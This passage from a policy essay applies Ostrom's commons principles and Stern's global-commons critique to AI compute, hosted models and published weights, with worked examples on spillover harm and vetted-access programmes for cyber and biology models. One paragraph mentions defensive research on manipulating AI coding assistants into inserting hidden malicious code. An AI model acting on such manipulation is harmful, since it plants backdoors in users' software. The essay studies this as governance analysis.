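The private figures are Epoch AI's, and the public ones are converted to H100-equivalents. Each chip in Isambard-AI and JUPITER counts as about one H100. In February 2025 the Commission described gigafactories with around 100,000 latest-generation chips each, and the newest chips at that time were each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in Epoch's supercomputer data. If the sites keep to that size, all seven together would have roughly as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using two and a half years before they are due to open. Newer chips would raise the total, but private sites are growing too. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and expects one Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the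 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute in 2026 alone, which is more than the EU hopes to raise for all seven sites.

So a safety standard that covered only public machines would leave most of the world's AI compute untouched, though public machines may still be large enough to do harm. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. That is a few tens of thousands of H100-equivalents per run, about the size of JUPITER. Adapting a model with published weights takes far less compute.

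### Sorting the layers

The two tests for a common-pool resource, whether it is subtractable and whether it is excludable, can also be used to classify the layers of AI. Besides private goods, public goods and common-pool resources, they identify what Ostrom called toll goods, such as journal subscriptions, which outsiders can easily be kept from using and members do not use up.

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep people out? | Kind of good |
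|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes | Yes, easily | Private good |
| Hosted access to a model | Only at busy times | Yes, mostly | Toll good that can get crowded |
| Published weights | No | No | Public good |
| Published test questions | Yes, training on them spoils them | No | Common-pool resource |
| Groundwater for cooling | Yes | Only at high cost | Common-pool resource |
| Safety while nobody misuses the system | No | No | Public good |

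Computing time is subtractable. Isambard-AI's chips provide about 48 million chip-hours a year, so a project that takes 5 million leaves 43 million for everyone else. Computing time is also excludable, because the operator can refuse anyone a login and the scheduling software can cut users off when their allowance runs out. By these two tests, it is a private good that a government chooses to give away.

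Overuse also affects a pasture and a supercomputer differently. Overgrazed grass grows back thinner, whereas a chip that ran flat out all night works practically as well in the morning. Heavy use can fill the queue, but the machine loses its value mainly through age, as faster chips come out, so a public programme has to keep buying. The problems of public compute are deciding who gets the hours and who pays for the next machine. Hardin's herdsmen had those problems too, but they could also destroy the pasture.

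Hosted access, where people use a model that stays on its provider's computers, is a mixed case. Answering one person does not wear out the model, but each answer occupies chips for a while, so users slow each other down at busy times. The provider can close accounts, although a banned user may come back under another name. Where sign-up is free and anonymous, hosted access starts to look like a common-pool resource.

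Economists would call published weights a public good because one download takes nothing from the next person and nobody can recall the copies. The term doesn't imply a benefit, so it would also apply to published weights that help people make weapons.

Test questions are a less obvious case. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, and many of these are public. If a developer trains a model on the questions, a high score is no longer good evidence of the model's ability, and once the questions and answers circulate in training data, the benchmark becomes less useful to everyone. Public benchmarks are therefore a common-pool resource. This matters for safety because public tests for dangerous abilities can lose their usefulness in the same way. Testers can protect a benchmark by keeping it secret, which makes it excludable again.

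### Safety as a global public good

Safety from misuse of these systems is a global public good. Protecting a person in Lima from an engineered epidemic takes nothing from a person in Lagos, and nobody can prevent a worldwide epidemic for only one of them. As with other public goods, each country may have too little incentive to pay for it. Suppose that screening the users of a public supercomputer costs 2 million dollars a year and prevents expected harm of 50 million dollars worldwide, of which 1 percent would have fallen on the country that pays. The world gains 48 million dollars, but the paying country loses 1.5 million. Most of the harm is spillover harm, which falls on people who do not use the resource, so a programme that answers only to its users and its treasury has little reason to count it.

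Economists also ask how individual contributions to a public good add up. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each landholder builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Preventing a catastrophe is somewhat similar. If each of *n* users has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of a year without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 900 users, about as many as NAIRR has teams, and an invented risk of one in ten thousand each, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 9 percent. Adding one user whose risk is one in ten raises it to about 18 percent, even though the other 900 are as careful as before.

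Safety can still be described as a common-pool resource. Clean air is a public good, but the air's capacity to absorb smoke is a common-pool resource, as in Hardin's pollution case, because every factory uses some of it and stopping them is hard. Society's capacity to cope with misuse of AI may be similar. Banks, hospitals and software maintainers can handle only so many AI-assisted frauds and break-ins, each incident takes staff time away from the others, and anyone with a capable model can add to the load. This description fits small, frequent harms but not a single catastrophe, because there is no tolerable amount of catastrophe to share out.

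Computing time and hosted access are not common-pool resources, because users are easy to exclude. The ability to exclude them also helps with safety, since an operator can make service conditional on a safety standard, which nobody can do with weights that are already public.

### Forty cells

So far the test has been Ostrom's own definition of a common-pool resource. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses a looser one and finds commons at every level of AI. The paper's premise is that writers on AI governance usually choose between the market, where firms own the resources, and the state, where a regulator commands, and that they neglect what communities can do for themselves. It sets out five layers that a community might hold in common:

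- data, the collections on which developers train and test models;
- compute;
- models and their weights;
- knowledge and evaluation, which takes in benchmarks, documentation standards and open software;
- energy, including water for cooling.

It combines each of these five layers with eight governance functions, which are Ostrom's eight principles under slightly different names. This gives forty cells, and an institution occupies whichever cells describe what it does. It defines a commons-governed AI institution as one that pools at least one layer and lets a particular community write its own rules on who may use that layer, who must contribute to it and who benefits. The definition excludes private control and command from above.

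Read strictly, that definition excludes the public programmes. Garrido-Merchán grants that administrators, not users, decide who is eligible for NAIRR and how much each project gets, and so calls it a "quasi-commons". EuroHPC is similarly far from being governed by its users. Yet the paper uses both as its examples of a "public compute commons", one of the ten typical forms it describes. Others include data cooperatives, whose members own and govern their pooled data, and groups that build open models together.

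Garrido-Merchán rates how developed each principle is in each of the ten forms, on a four-point scale from nascent to mature. Monitoring is strong for compute and models. Public compute is strong on monitoring, official recognition and nesting, since EuroHPC has national centres within a European body, but weak on collective choice. Graduated sanctions are the least developed principle, and none of the ten forms is strong on them. For example, hospitals that train a model jointly without pooling their patients' records can expel a member that sends corrupted results, but they have no smaller penalty.

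Garrido-Merchán rightly calls the grid "a map, not a measurement", because the ratings are one researcher's synthesis of published work. Baggio and colleagues had three coders per case and a record of which cases had failed, and Garrido-Merchán had neither. The ratings for collective choice and sanctions are still plausible, because anyone can check them against the programmes' own descriptions.

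The high rating for monitoring is more doubtful. It rests largely on compute being easy to measure, but a meter shows how many hours a project used, not what it used them for. One NAIRR project, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code into programs. It is defensive research, and NSF presents it as a success, but an attacker doing the same work would use about as many hours. Counting chip-hours also doesn't make the monitors accountable to the users, which is the half of Ostrom's fourth principle that failed systems more often lacked in the cases Cox and colleagues reviewed.

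The paper's main conclusion is that a commons that pools only one layer is fragile and that those that last pool several. For instance, if users train a model on a shared public supercomputer, a company could still restrict access to the resulting weights. The reasoning makes sense, but there is little evidence that multi-layer commons last. The paper's main example is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that an open collaboration of researchers trained on a national supercomputer and released in 2022 with its carbon footprint measured. BLOOM shows that people can combine layers once, but not that the combination lasts. Another supposedly durable form, a "public AI" initiative spanning all five layers, is by the paper's own account an aspiration "only partly realized".

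### Does needing upkeep make something a commons?

All five layers qualify because Garrido-Merchán uses a looser test. A resource "need only be subtractable in some governance-relevant dimension", meaning that uncontrolled use or too little upkeep degrades it. Copying a dataset leaves no less of it for others, but the people who clean it, document it and defend its licence have limited time.

In their edited volume *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued that knowledge can be a commons even though one person's knowing something leaves no less for others, because the facilities that store and transmit it, and the labour that keeps it reliable, can be overloaded or neglected. A free software project, for example, can decline when its only maintainer gives up. Their argument also takes account of what people contribute to a commons, which the simple picture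 of overgrazing leaves out.

Nearly everything needs upkeep. A lighthouse needs oil for its lamp and a keeper, whose hours are limited, so it is subtractable in a governance-relevant dimension, and so is an army. If those count, the line between public goods and common-pool resources disappears. Hess and Ostrom kept that line. Their chart of goods put useful knowledge among the public goods, libraries among the common-pool resources and personal computers among the private goods. They called knowledge a commons because people share it and can fail to look after it. That describes how people manage knowledge and doesn't change its classification as a good.

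The five layers also differ in how much they depend on the looser test. Compute and energy pass without it, and benchmarks pass on the ordinary meaning of subtractable. Data is arguable, because heavy copying by AI developers has led some rights-holders to withdraw material. Current use can therefore leave less for later users, although no single copy does. The case is weakest for models. Garrido-Merchán points out that a developer chooses whether to publish the weights, and that information about how developers built a model is scarce. Both points are true, but neither involves one user leaving less for another.

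A defender could drop subtractability altogether. Elsewhere in the paper, Garrido-Merchán writes that a commons is distinguished by collective decision rights, and that how far use depletes the resource affects only how hard it is to sustain. This definition is coherent, and it would cover a jointly run supercomputer as well as a village forest. But the evidence for the eight principles comes from forests, fisheries and canals, where use does deplete the resource, and it may not apply to other kinds of resource. To extend the principles, Garrido-Merchán relies on a large study of open-source software by Charles Schweik and Robert English (2012), which linked success to clear governance, low barriers to contribution and active maintenance. Garrido-Merchán treats these findings as Ostrom's principles in another setting, but the match is loose. Low barriers to contribution fit poorly with a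 rule that fixes who the members are, and active maintenance is not on Ostrom's list.

If published weights are a commons because they need upkeep, its rules concern who pays for hosting, documentation and repairs. They don't limit use, because no amount of use harms the weights. A safety standard does limit use, because some uses harm other people. An irrigator who steals water takes it from neighbours, who have good reason to object, whereas someone who uses Apertus to write fraudulent letters leaves every other user's copy unchanged.

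## Do lessons from local commons apply to a global, dangerous resource?

Ostrom drew her principles from places where the people who could ruin a resource also lived off it. Paul Stern, a social scientist at the US National Research Council, had worried since the 1970s about how people manage resources in larger settings. In his early laboratory experiments, small groups chose between driving alone and sharing a car while the oil ran down. He doubted that the results would hold for a nation of drivers, who can't all talk face to face. Some studies of American energy-saving programmes supported him, finding that programmes sponsored by community groups or town-owned utilities did better than similar ones from larger, more distant organisations. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked how far Ostrom's principles apply to global resources, such as the climate, and to the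 risks of new technologies.

### Six features of a local commons

Stern listed six features that the commons in Ostrom's tradition tend to share.

1. They cover a small area, typically from tens to thousands of square kilometres.
2. They have between tens and a few thousand users.
3. People degrade them by doing something on purpose. A fisher sets out to take fish and knows that the fish are gone afterwards.
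4. The harm stays among the users, so the people with a reason to overuse the resource also have a shared reason to preserve it.
5. The users have a common culture and common institutions.
6. The users can learn from mistakes, because the resource recovers within living memory and behaves in much the same way from one decade to the next.

The climate has none of these. Billions of people affect it, mostly as a by-product of travelling or heating a house, and much of the damage falls on other continents and later generations. Carbon dioxide also keeps changing the climate for at least a thousand years, so people can't undo a failure and start again.

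Shared AI lies somewhere between a village pasture and the climate, and its position depends on what people share.

| Feature | Public compute centre | Hosted public model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small area | Yes for the machine, though users log in from elsewhere | Yes for the machine, though users may be anywhere | No |
| Tens to a few thousand users | Usually | Only if people must apply | No, and nobody can count them |
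| Users knowingly draw on the resource | Yes | Partly | No, copying takes nothing |
| Harm stays among users | Queues do, misuse does not | Queues do, misuse does not | No |
| Shared culture | Largely | Only if people must apply | No |
| Room to learn from mistakes | Yes, short of catastrophe | Yes, short of catastrophe | Little, because nobody can recall a release |

The compute centre most resembles a local commons. NAIRR's teams, about 900 of them, are within Stern's range, and most of their members know the customs of academic research. An operator who allocates hours badly one year can change the allocation the next. Stern also asked whether people can learn from experience in other places, which is hard with only one climate. It is easier with public compute, since the United States, the EU, Britain and India all run different schemes and can study each other's. But public compute is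 less stable, because chips and models change so much within a few years that a rule written for one generation of users may not suit the next.

A hosted model that a health ministry offers to registered hospitals would be much like the compute centre. A hosted model open to anyone could have millions of users with little in common. Published weights meet almost none of the conditions. If a developer discovers after release that a model gives dangerous help, it can correct the next version but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

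Stern's third feature needs a further distinction for AI. He contrasted people who knowingly take from a resource with people who damage it as a side effect. Neither description fits an attacker, who wants the damage. A herdsman who overgrazes a pasture would still prefer thick grass. Ostrom's account of compliance relies on this preference, because her users in effect promise to follow the rules if the others do. Knowing that others follow the rules gives someone who intends harm no reason to follow them.

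Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009), in *Generic Lessons Learned about Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, a report for the US Department of Energy, observed that enthusiasts tend to ignore information about a technology's risks, while malevolent people may take up the technology because of that information. A public warning that a model can help with some attack therefore informs attackers as well as honest users.

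### Who gains and who suffers

Stern's fourth feature, that the harm stays among the users, matters most for Ostrom's argument. In the invented pasture from the first section, an agreement to keep 11 animals each instead of 20 is worth 810 dollars to every herdsman. When one of them breaks it, everyone harmed is a member and can raise the matter at the next meeting.

A biology model, meaning an AI model trained on genetic or protein data, can suggest changes to a protein or a virus. Scientists could use it to design vaccines, but somebody else might use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), made a similar point about synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from standard parts. Standard parts lower the cost and skill required, which may help small firms and developing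 countries but may also increase harm to security and the environment.

Suppose that 1,000 scientists share a publicly hosted biology model. Screening every request for signs of weapons work would cost each of them 500 dollars a year in delays, or 500,000 dollars in all. Without screening, there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that does 100 billion dollars of damage, so the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. If screening removed all of that harm, which is a generous assumption, it would avoid 20 dollars of harm for every dollar spent. But the scientists are only 1,000 of about 8 billion people, and if they suffer no more than anyone else, their combined share of the expected harm is 1.25 dollars a year.

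If the scientists voted on their own financial interests, they would reject screening, since it costs them $500,000 and saves them $1.25. The herdsmen got into trouble because each acted alone, and Ostrom's laboratory groups did better once their members could talk. The scientists could all attend a meeting, share honest figures, and still choose the worse outcome for everybody else. Their conflict is with outsiders, not with one another as in overgrazing, so better self-government among them would not settle it. Stern raised the same difficulty about global commons when he asked what would lead the main degraders to write protective rules if they can push much of the harm onto others.

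Real scientists care about strangers, and many would accept 500 dollars' worth of delay to help prevent an epidemic. They would also fear losing the model. Suppose the model is worth 20,000 dollars a year to each of them, and the authorities would close it for ten years after an epidemic. Closure would cost the group 200 million dollars, but at odds of one in 10,000 the group's expected loss is 20,000 dollars a year, far below the cost of screening.

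Smaller and more frequent violations give a different result. If the authorities closed the model for a year after any serious breach, and a breach had a one in ten chance each year without screening, the expected loss would be 2 million dollars and the scientists would vote to screen. So an outside authority can give users a stake in the harm they cause. Stern mentioned a milder version, in which companies accept costly environmental rules to protect their reputation with customers and investors. In both cases the incentive comes from outside the group, whereas the herdsmen had an incentive because they depended on the grass.

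Overgrazing takes many animals, and the grass gets thinner before it disappears. But one scientist, or one thief with a scientist's password, would be enough to cause an epidemic, and the other users might have no warning. Angle's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) called the shortage of risk reduction especially urgent where one group can develop and use a technology with worldwide effects on its own.

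### Stern's revised list

Stern still thought that most of Ostrom's principles could carry over. His verdicts cover both the degradation of global resources and technological risks.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Difficulties Stern saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | A line around the users has little meaning when the resource is the whole planet |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | Possibly | The planet has too many conditions to specify, and no world authority can enforce the rules |
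| 3. Collective choice | Yes | There are too many users, the winners and losers are different people, and the science is hard to follow |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Yes | Large users are best placed to report and have reason to underreport |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | The parties live under different legal systems, which limits anyone's authority to punish |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Yes | The parties lack a common political system, and some are not born yet |
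| 7. Right to organise | Yes | Local bodies may push their costs onto outsiders |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Yes | Same as for the right to organise |

He then rewrote several principles. Collective choice became meaningful participation by all the "interested and affected parties". Monitoring had to be independent of the users and accountable to those parties. He merged the last two principles into one, under which higher authorities help lower ones make rules by delegating power where needed and supplying knowledge and other resources.

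The phrase "interested and affected parties" changes the list more than it first seems to. In a village, the people who use the pasture are also the ones who are bound by its rules and suffer from overgrazing. Stern gave a voice to those who suffer, wherever they live. That answers the problem with the scientists' vote, because screening easily wins a vote in which all 8 billion people count. But Ostrom's irrigators also made good rules because they knew the canal and had to obey the rules themselves. The future victims of an epidemic know nothing about the model and don't know that they will be victims. Someone has to represent them, and a representative may lack both the knowledge and the stake that made the irrigators competent. Stern asked how billions of people could take part meaningfully in decisions about systems that even experts struggle to understand.

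For a dangerous resource, Stern's "yes" for the right to organise is also closer to "sometimes". Ostrom wanted officials to leave the users' rules in place, but Stern warned that this can be counterproductive when local users can shift burdens onto others, and that higher authorities may have to restrict local autonomy in some respects. In the example, an authority that respected the scientists' decision would leave the model unscreened.

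Stern's "no" on boundaries is too strong for much of AI. He wrote that drawing boundaries around a global commons is "not a meaningful exercise", because nobody can be outside the climate. But a supercomputer's operators can limit access to people with accounts. His conclusion does apply to published model weights and to the people at risk, who could be anywhere.

He illustrated his "possibly" on local fit with an example that is useful for AI. Because the effects of carbon dioxide are irreversible on human time scales, some researchers had proposed budgets for total emissions over a long period, such as 40 years, instead of targets for a single future year. Such a budget fits a physical fact about the resource. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a fitting rule would require the dangerous-ability tests before release, whereas a hosted model leaves some room for correction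 afterwards.

Stern also added four principles of his own:

- invest in science, to understand the resource, its users and the people whom its use affects;
- combine scientific analysis with wide public deliberation;
- plan for institutions to adapt as knowledge changes;
- use a mixture of institutional types.

He wanted deliberation partly because people who use a poorly understood resource are tempted to believe the most optimistic forecast. A developer with a release date faces the same temptation. His advice on adaptation works well for fraud or queue-jumping, which happen often enough for people to learn from them, but it helps less against a first catastrophe. Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues pointed out that the nature of a new technology's hazards may be unknown until they occur, so there is little information for calculating risk by the usual methods.

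These verdicts rest on reasoning, with little quantitative evidence. Stern acknowledged that global commons offer few successes to derive principles from. The 2009 report called its shorter list for emerging technologies "working hypotheses". It also gave a reason for caution that applies directly to AI, which is that research on the commons mostly concerns people using up something good, whereas governing dangerous technologies means stopping people from creating something bad.

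### The case for carrying the lessons over

Two decades earlier, Ostrom had defended the wider use of her findings. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (McGinnis and Ostrom, 1992) gave three reasons why research on small groups bears on cooperation between states. Many local and global problems are similar in substance. The logic of the situation is the same at both levels, so similar principles should explain success. And a global arrangement that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last.

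Their second reason partly answers the spillover problem. Suppose the members are 50 countries instead of 1,000 scientists, each country hosts one unscreened biology model like the one above, and all the harm is shared equally among them. Each model then costs each country 200,000 dollars a year. A country that screens its own model pays 500,000 in delays and saves itself 200,000, so it loses 300,000 by acting alone. If all 50 screen, each pays 500,000 and avoids 10 million in harm. The countries are in the same position as the herders on Hardin's pasture. When the members are states, the harm that spilled over to outsiders in the scientists' case falls on the members themselves, and 50 is a small number compared with the commons that Ostrom studied.

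The example leaves out three problems. Countries without a model would also suffer in an epidemic, but they have no screening to offer in a bargain. Governments may value the dangerous ability for military reasons, whereas no herdsman wants a bare pasture. And a state that signs the agreement must still get its own scientists to comply, which brings back the problem of the original vote. Still, the argument gives a reason to look for Ostrom's kind of cooperation among governments, whose interests are closer to those of her villagers, and to expect less of it from users alone.

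Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, supplied evidence for the other two reasons. Their main example of global success was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Before the treaty, the concentration of these chemicals in the air was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. The rise slowed by the early 1990s and the concentration then appeared to level off, while carbon dioxide kept increasing. Ozone loss is a spillover harm, since it also affects people who never used the chemicals, and states dealt with it anyway. But it was easier to govern because the chemicals accumulated over years, scientists could measure them in the air, and nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer. Misuse of a dangerous model may meet none of these conditions.

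Evidence from fisheries supports the third reason. Canadian officials set generous catch limits for northern cod in the 1980s because government scientists believed the stock was recovering. Inshore fishers, who were catching smaller and smaller fish, doubted it, and the stock later collapsed. In Maine, fishers largely ignored limits on ground fish because they did not trust the models behind them, while lobster fishers complied with rules they had strongly influenced. Dietz and colleagues credited those rules with saving the lobster fishery from destruction, but thought they probably did not cause the sharp rise in catches after 1986. These cases suggest that a distant safety authority should listen to the staff who run the machines, who may notice strange use before officials do.

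Dietz and colleagues also found that a commons is easier to govern when people can monitor the resource at low cost, conditions change at a moderate pace, users meet often enough to build trust, outsiders can be excluded at low cost, and users support enforcement. They noted that few places meet all five conditions. A public compute centre can exclude outsiders cheaply, but its conditions change too fast. Dietz and colleagues wrote that the principles seemed to apply to regional and global resources but were "less well tested" there.

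The limited evidence for applying Ostrom's principles to large resources remains a serious weakness. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues placed large resources that need international cooperation among the hardest to manage. *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (2014) tested the principles at larger scales, but on only five cases, including the ozone layer, the Rhine and Atlantic bluefin tuna, compared with 77 in the review by Cox and colleagues.

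*Unbundling the Global Commons* proposes using Ostrom's principles more modestly, to help break a global problem into parts. On this view, smaller bodies can govern most of the parts, and the rest need international action. For shared AI, the centre that allocates computing time would govern it, whoever hosts the model would handle everyday abuse, and catastrophic misuse would need international action. This division is sensible, but it leaves the most dangerous part to the international level, where Ostrom's principles have the least evidence behind them.

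### Strangers who write software together

Open-source software is a test of another of Stern's features, the shared culture of a village, because its contributors may live on different continents and never meet. Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, asked why some projects keep going while others die. They used records of 107,747 projects from 2006 and 174,333 from 2009, all on SourceForge, then perhaps the largest site of its kind. They also invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to take a survey and received 1,403 usable answers, a rate of less than 3 percent. They counted a small team that kept working as a success, just as they did Linux, which grew from one developer to hundreds. People who had abandoned a project presumably had the least reason to reply, so the survey may overrepresent surviving projects.

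According to P2P Foundation's *Study of Open-Source Software Commons*, Schweik and English found that projects did better with a clear early vision, useful software, well-defined goals and leaders who did some of the work themselves. None of these factors requires a small local community. But David Bollier, in *Why do some software commons succeed and others fail*, noted that participants in long-lasting natural commons such as forests and fisheries tend to have a say in how things are run, while software projects leave more of the major decisions to a few people whose authority the others accept on merit. Collective choice, one of the principles better supported by the case counts, therefore seems to matter less in software.

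Schweik and English's study shows that scattered strangers can build and maintain something valuable, which is encouraging for public models that need constant upkeep. It offers much less on safety. The study measured failure as abandonment, so a project whose code ended up inside malicious software would still have counted as a success if its team kept working. Open-source projects have a boundary around who can change the official version, which a few developers control, but their licences let anyone use the code. The makers of Apertus could run it that way for decades without preventing any misuse.

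### Ostrom's rules in an evolutionary model

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, takes a more mathematical route to AI, using the multilevel Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation tracks how the average of some trait changes when both groups and the individuals inside them grow at different rates:

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*ᵍ, *π*ᵍ) + E[Cov(*w*ᵢ, *π*ᵢ)]

*π* is the trait, *w* is fitness, or how fast its holder multiplies, and *w̄* is average fitness. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second term measures the same relation among individuals within each group, averaged over all the groups. Harré applies the equation to firms, teams and the AI agents working in them, with performance as the trait, and adds terms for people, AI agents and the interaction between them. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators",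 rules that change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes worthwhile. The worked example is graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

An invented example shows how the two terms can work against each other. Two firms of equal size run AI agents. In the first, 80 percent of the agents follow a safety rule, and in the second, 20 percent do. Customers prefer the careful firm, which grows by 20 percent while the other shrinks by 20 percent. But inside each firm, agents that break the rule finish more work, so managers copy them more, which makes their fitness 0.25 higher than that of the others. The term between firms is +0.06 and the term within firms is −0.04. Because average fitness is 1, the change is the sum of the two terms, and the overall share of agents following the rule rises from 50 to 52 percent.

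That result depends on customers caring whether a firm cuts corners. If the harm falls on outsiders, customers may have no reason to prefer the careful firm, and the two firms may grow equally fast. If they do, the first term is zero, and the share following the rule falls to 46 percent. Victims who belong to no firm have no fitness or trait in the equation, so their losses count only if someone includes them in the definition of performance or in the rules.

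Harré's version also omits the term in the full Price equation for traits that change from one round to the next. Without it, a firm's average can shift only because some members multiply faster than others, although Harré elsewhere describes the agents as learners. Harré prefers the equation because it makes no assumption about causes, so it can describe safer firms growing faster without showing that Ostrom's rules produced that pattern. Selection in the model also needs many groups and repeated rounds. With a handful of frontier developers, there are few groups, and a catastrophe could end the process in the first round.

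## Who may use the resource, and can anyone be kept out?

Ostrom's first principle covers two boundaries, one around the users and one around the resource. In Törbel, the first was membership in the village association and the second was the edge of the mountain pasture.

An AI developer can set the user boundary and the resource boundary separately, even for a single model. Anthropic sells access to Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for users it has vetted. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They differ in their safeguards, which in Fable block or limit risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. The user boundary determines who gets Mythos, and the resource boundary separates the requests that Fable blocks or limits from the rest.

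The lines are easiest to hold for computing time, harder for a hosted model and impossible for published weights.

### Computing time

The American, European, British and Indian programmes all decide eligibility mainly by where applicants work. NAIRR accepts researchers and educators at US universities, non-profits and public agencies, as well as start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation physically located in the US. US citizenship is not required unless a particular machine has its own rule (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

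EuroHPC's AI factories also take applications from some countries outside the EU, and EuroHPC JU lists Britain, Türkiye and Tunisia among them. Britain wants projects that take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *Access to Dawn*, the University of Cambridge's guide to one of the British machines. India admits start-ups that a government department has recognised. For recognition, IndiaAI requires a firm to be incorporated in India, be no more than ten years old and have an annual turnover below one billion rupees.

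The programmes differ more in how they check identity. NAIRR considers requests only from institutional email addresses. Users of the British portal can log in with a verified email address and a one-time code, according to UKRI, the national research funder. India's checks are the most demanding. Users log in through a state digital identity service such as DigiLocker, and officials verify their details before they can request computing time, according to IndiaAI. A university email address shows only that someone has access to the account, and that person may have stolen the password.

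Small allocations come quickly. According to EuroHPC JU, evaluation for its entry-level route is limited to two working days and consists of an eligibility check and a technical check. Small firms that need more can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) within four working days, according to *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, also from EuroHPC JU. The industry association ADRA (2025) told its members that firms that have won a particular EU innovation award skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. Two to four working days is enough time to confirm that a firm exists, but leaves little time to consider what its model could do.

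This is reasonable for small allocations, since 50,000 GPU-hours is about 23 chips running for three months. But Britain's largest route offers up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, which is enough to run 320 chips continuously for six months. Its priority subjects include engineering biology, where misuse could be among the most harmful. A rule about the laboratory's location is of little help in judging such a project.

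These eligibility rules do well at keeping most of the machine's benefit in the place whose taxpayers pay for it, broadly in line with Ostrom's second principle. Schemes that aimed only to prevent harm would select applicants more by purpose than by location.

A boundary can also keep out too many people. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, reported that the Indian portal had just over 300 users almost a year after its launch. Only 15,114 of its roughly 40,000 chips were in use, which the paper suggests may be due to bureaucratic hurdles. Keeping a herder off a pasture leaves more grass for the next day, but an unused chip-hour is lost, so excluding people from an idle machine saves nothing for others.

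### Vetted users of a hosted model

Companies guard their strongest cyber models more closely than governments guard their supercomputers because attackers could misuse the models. In testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a publicly known weakness in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Defenders want that ability so they can find out which weaknesses matter most, but attackers also want it to break into systems.

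Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of access in October. The table gives the terms from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
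| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weak points | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | The same for critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such proof can instead show a year-old registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check with a third party, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest tier.

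Every tier bars mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members also may not pass their access on, since one careless member could otherwise let in everybody. A security firm may use the model on its own systems, but needs separate approval to use it for clients. Under the main form of that approval, the firm's staff review everything before delivery, and clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Törbel's rule about outsiders who bought land also kept members from passing on their access.

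Biology has a parallel scheme. Life scientists can apply for the advanced abilities of Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Google offers its specialised cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, through a programme called Fairwind. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms get access first, and members must restrict use to their own security staff and protect accounts with more than a password. More than 650 partners had joined when the programme began in September, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Two months earlier, Google had released the previous version to selected partners without publishing its selection criteria, as TechRepublic noted in *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

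Some of these boundaries are meant to be temporary. Google gave its most capable general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cyber defenders in late October 2026. About two weeks later, on 10 November, it opened the model to paying developers, businesses and consumers on a plan that costs $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

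Flynn says early access is meant to create an "adaptation window", in which defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. In an invented example, defenders with a restricted model repair a tenth of their remaining flaws each month. They still have 95 percent of the flaws after two weeks, 53 percent after six months and 28 percent after a year. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview, the first in the series, within six to twelve months. On those numbers, a boundary that is certain to fail is still worth having if it lasts months. But a hospital that never got access still has all of its flaws when the window closes.

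### Who was left out

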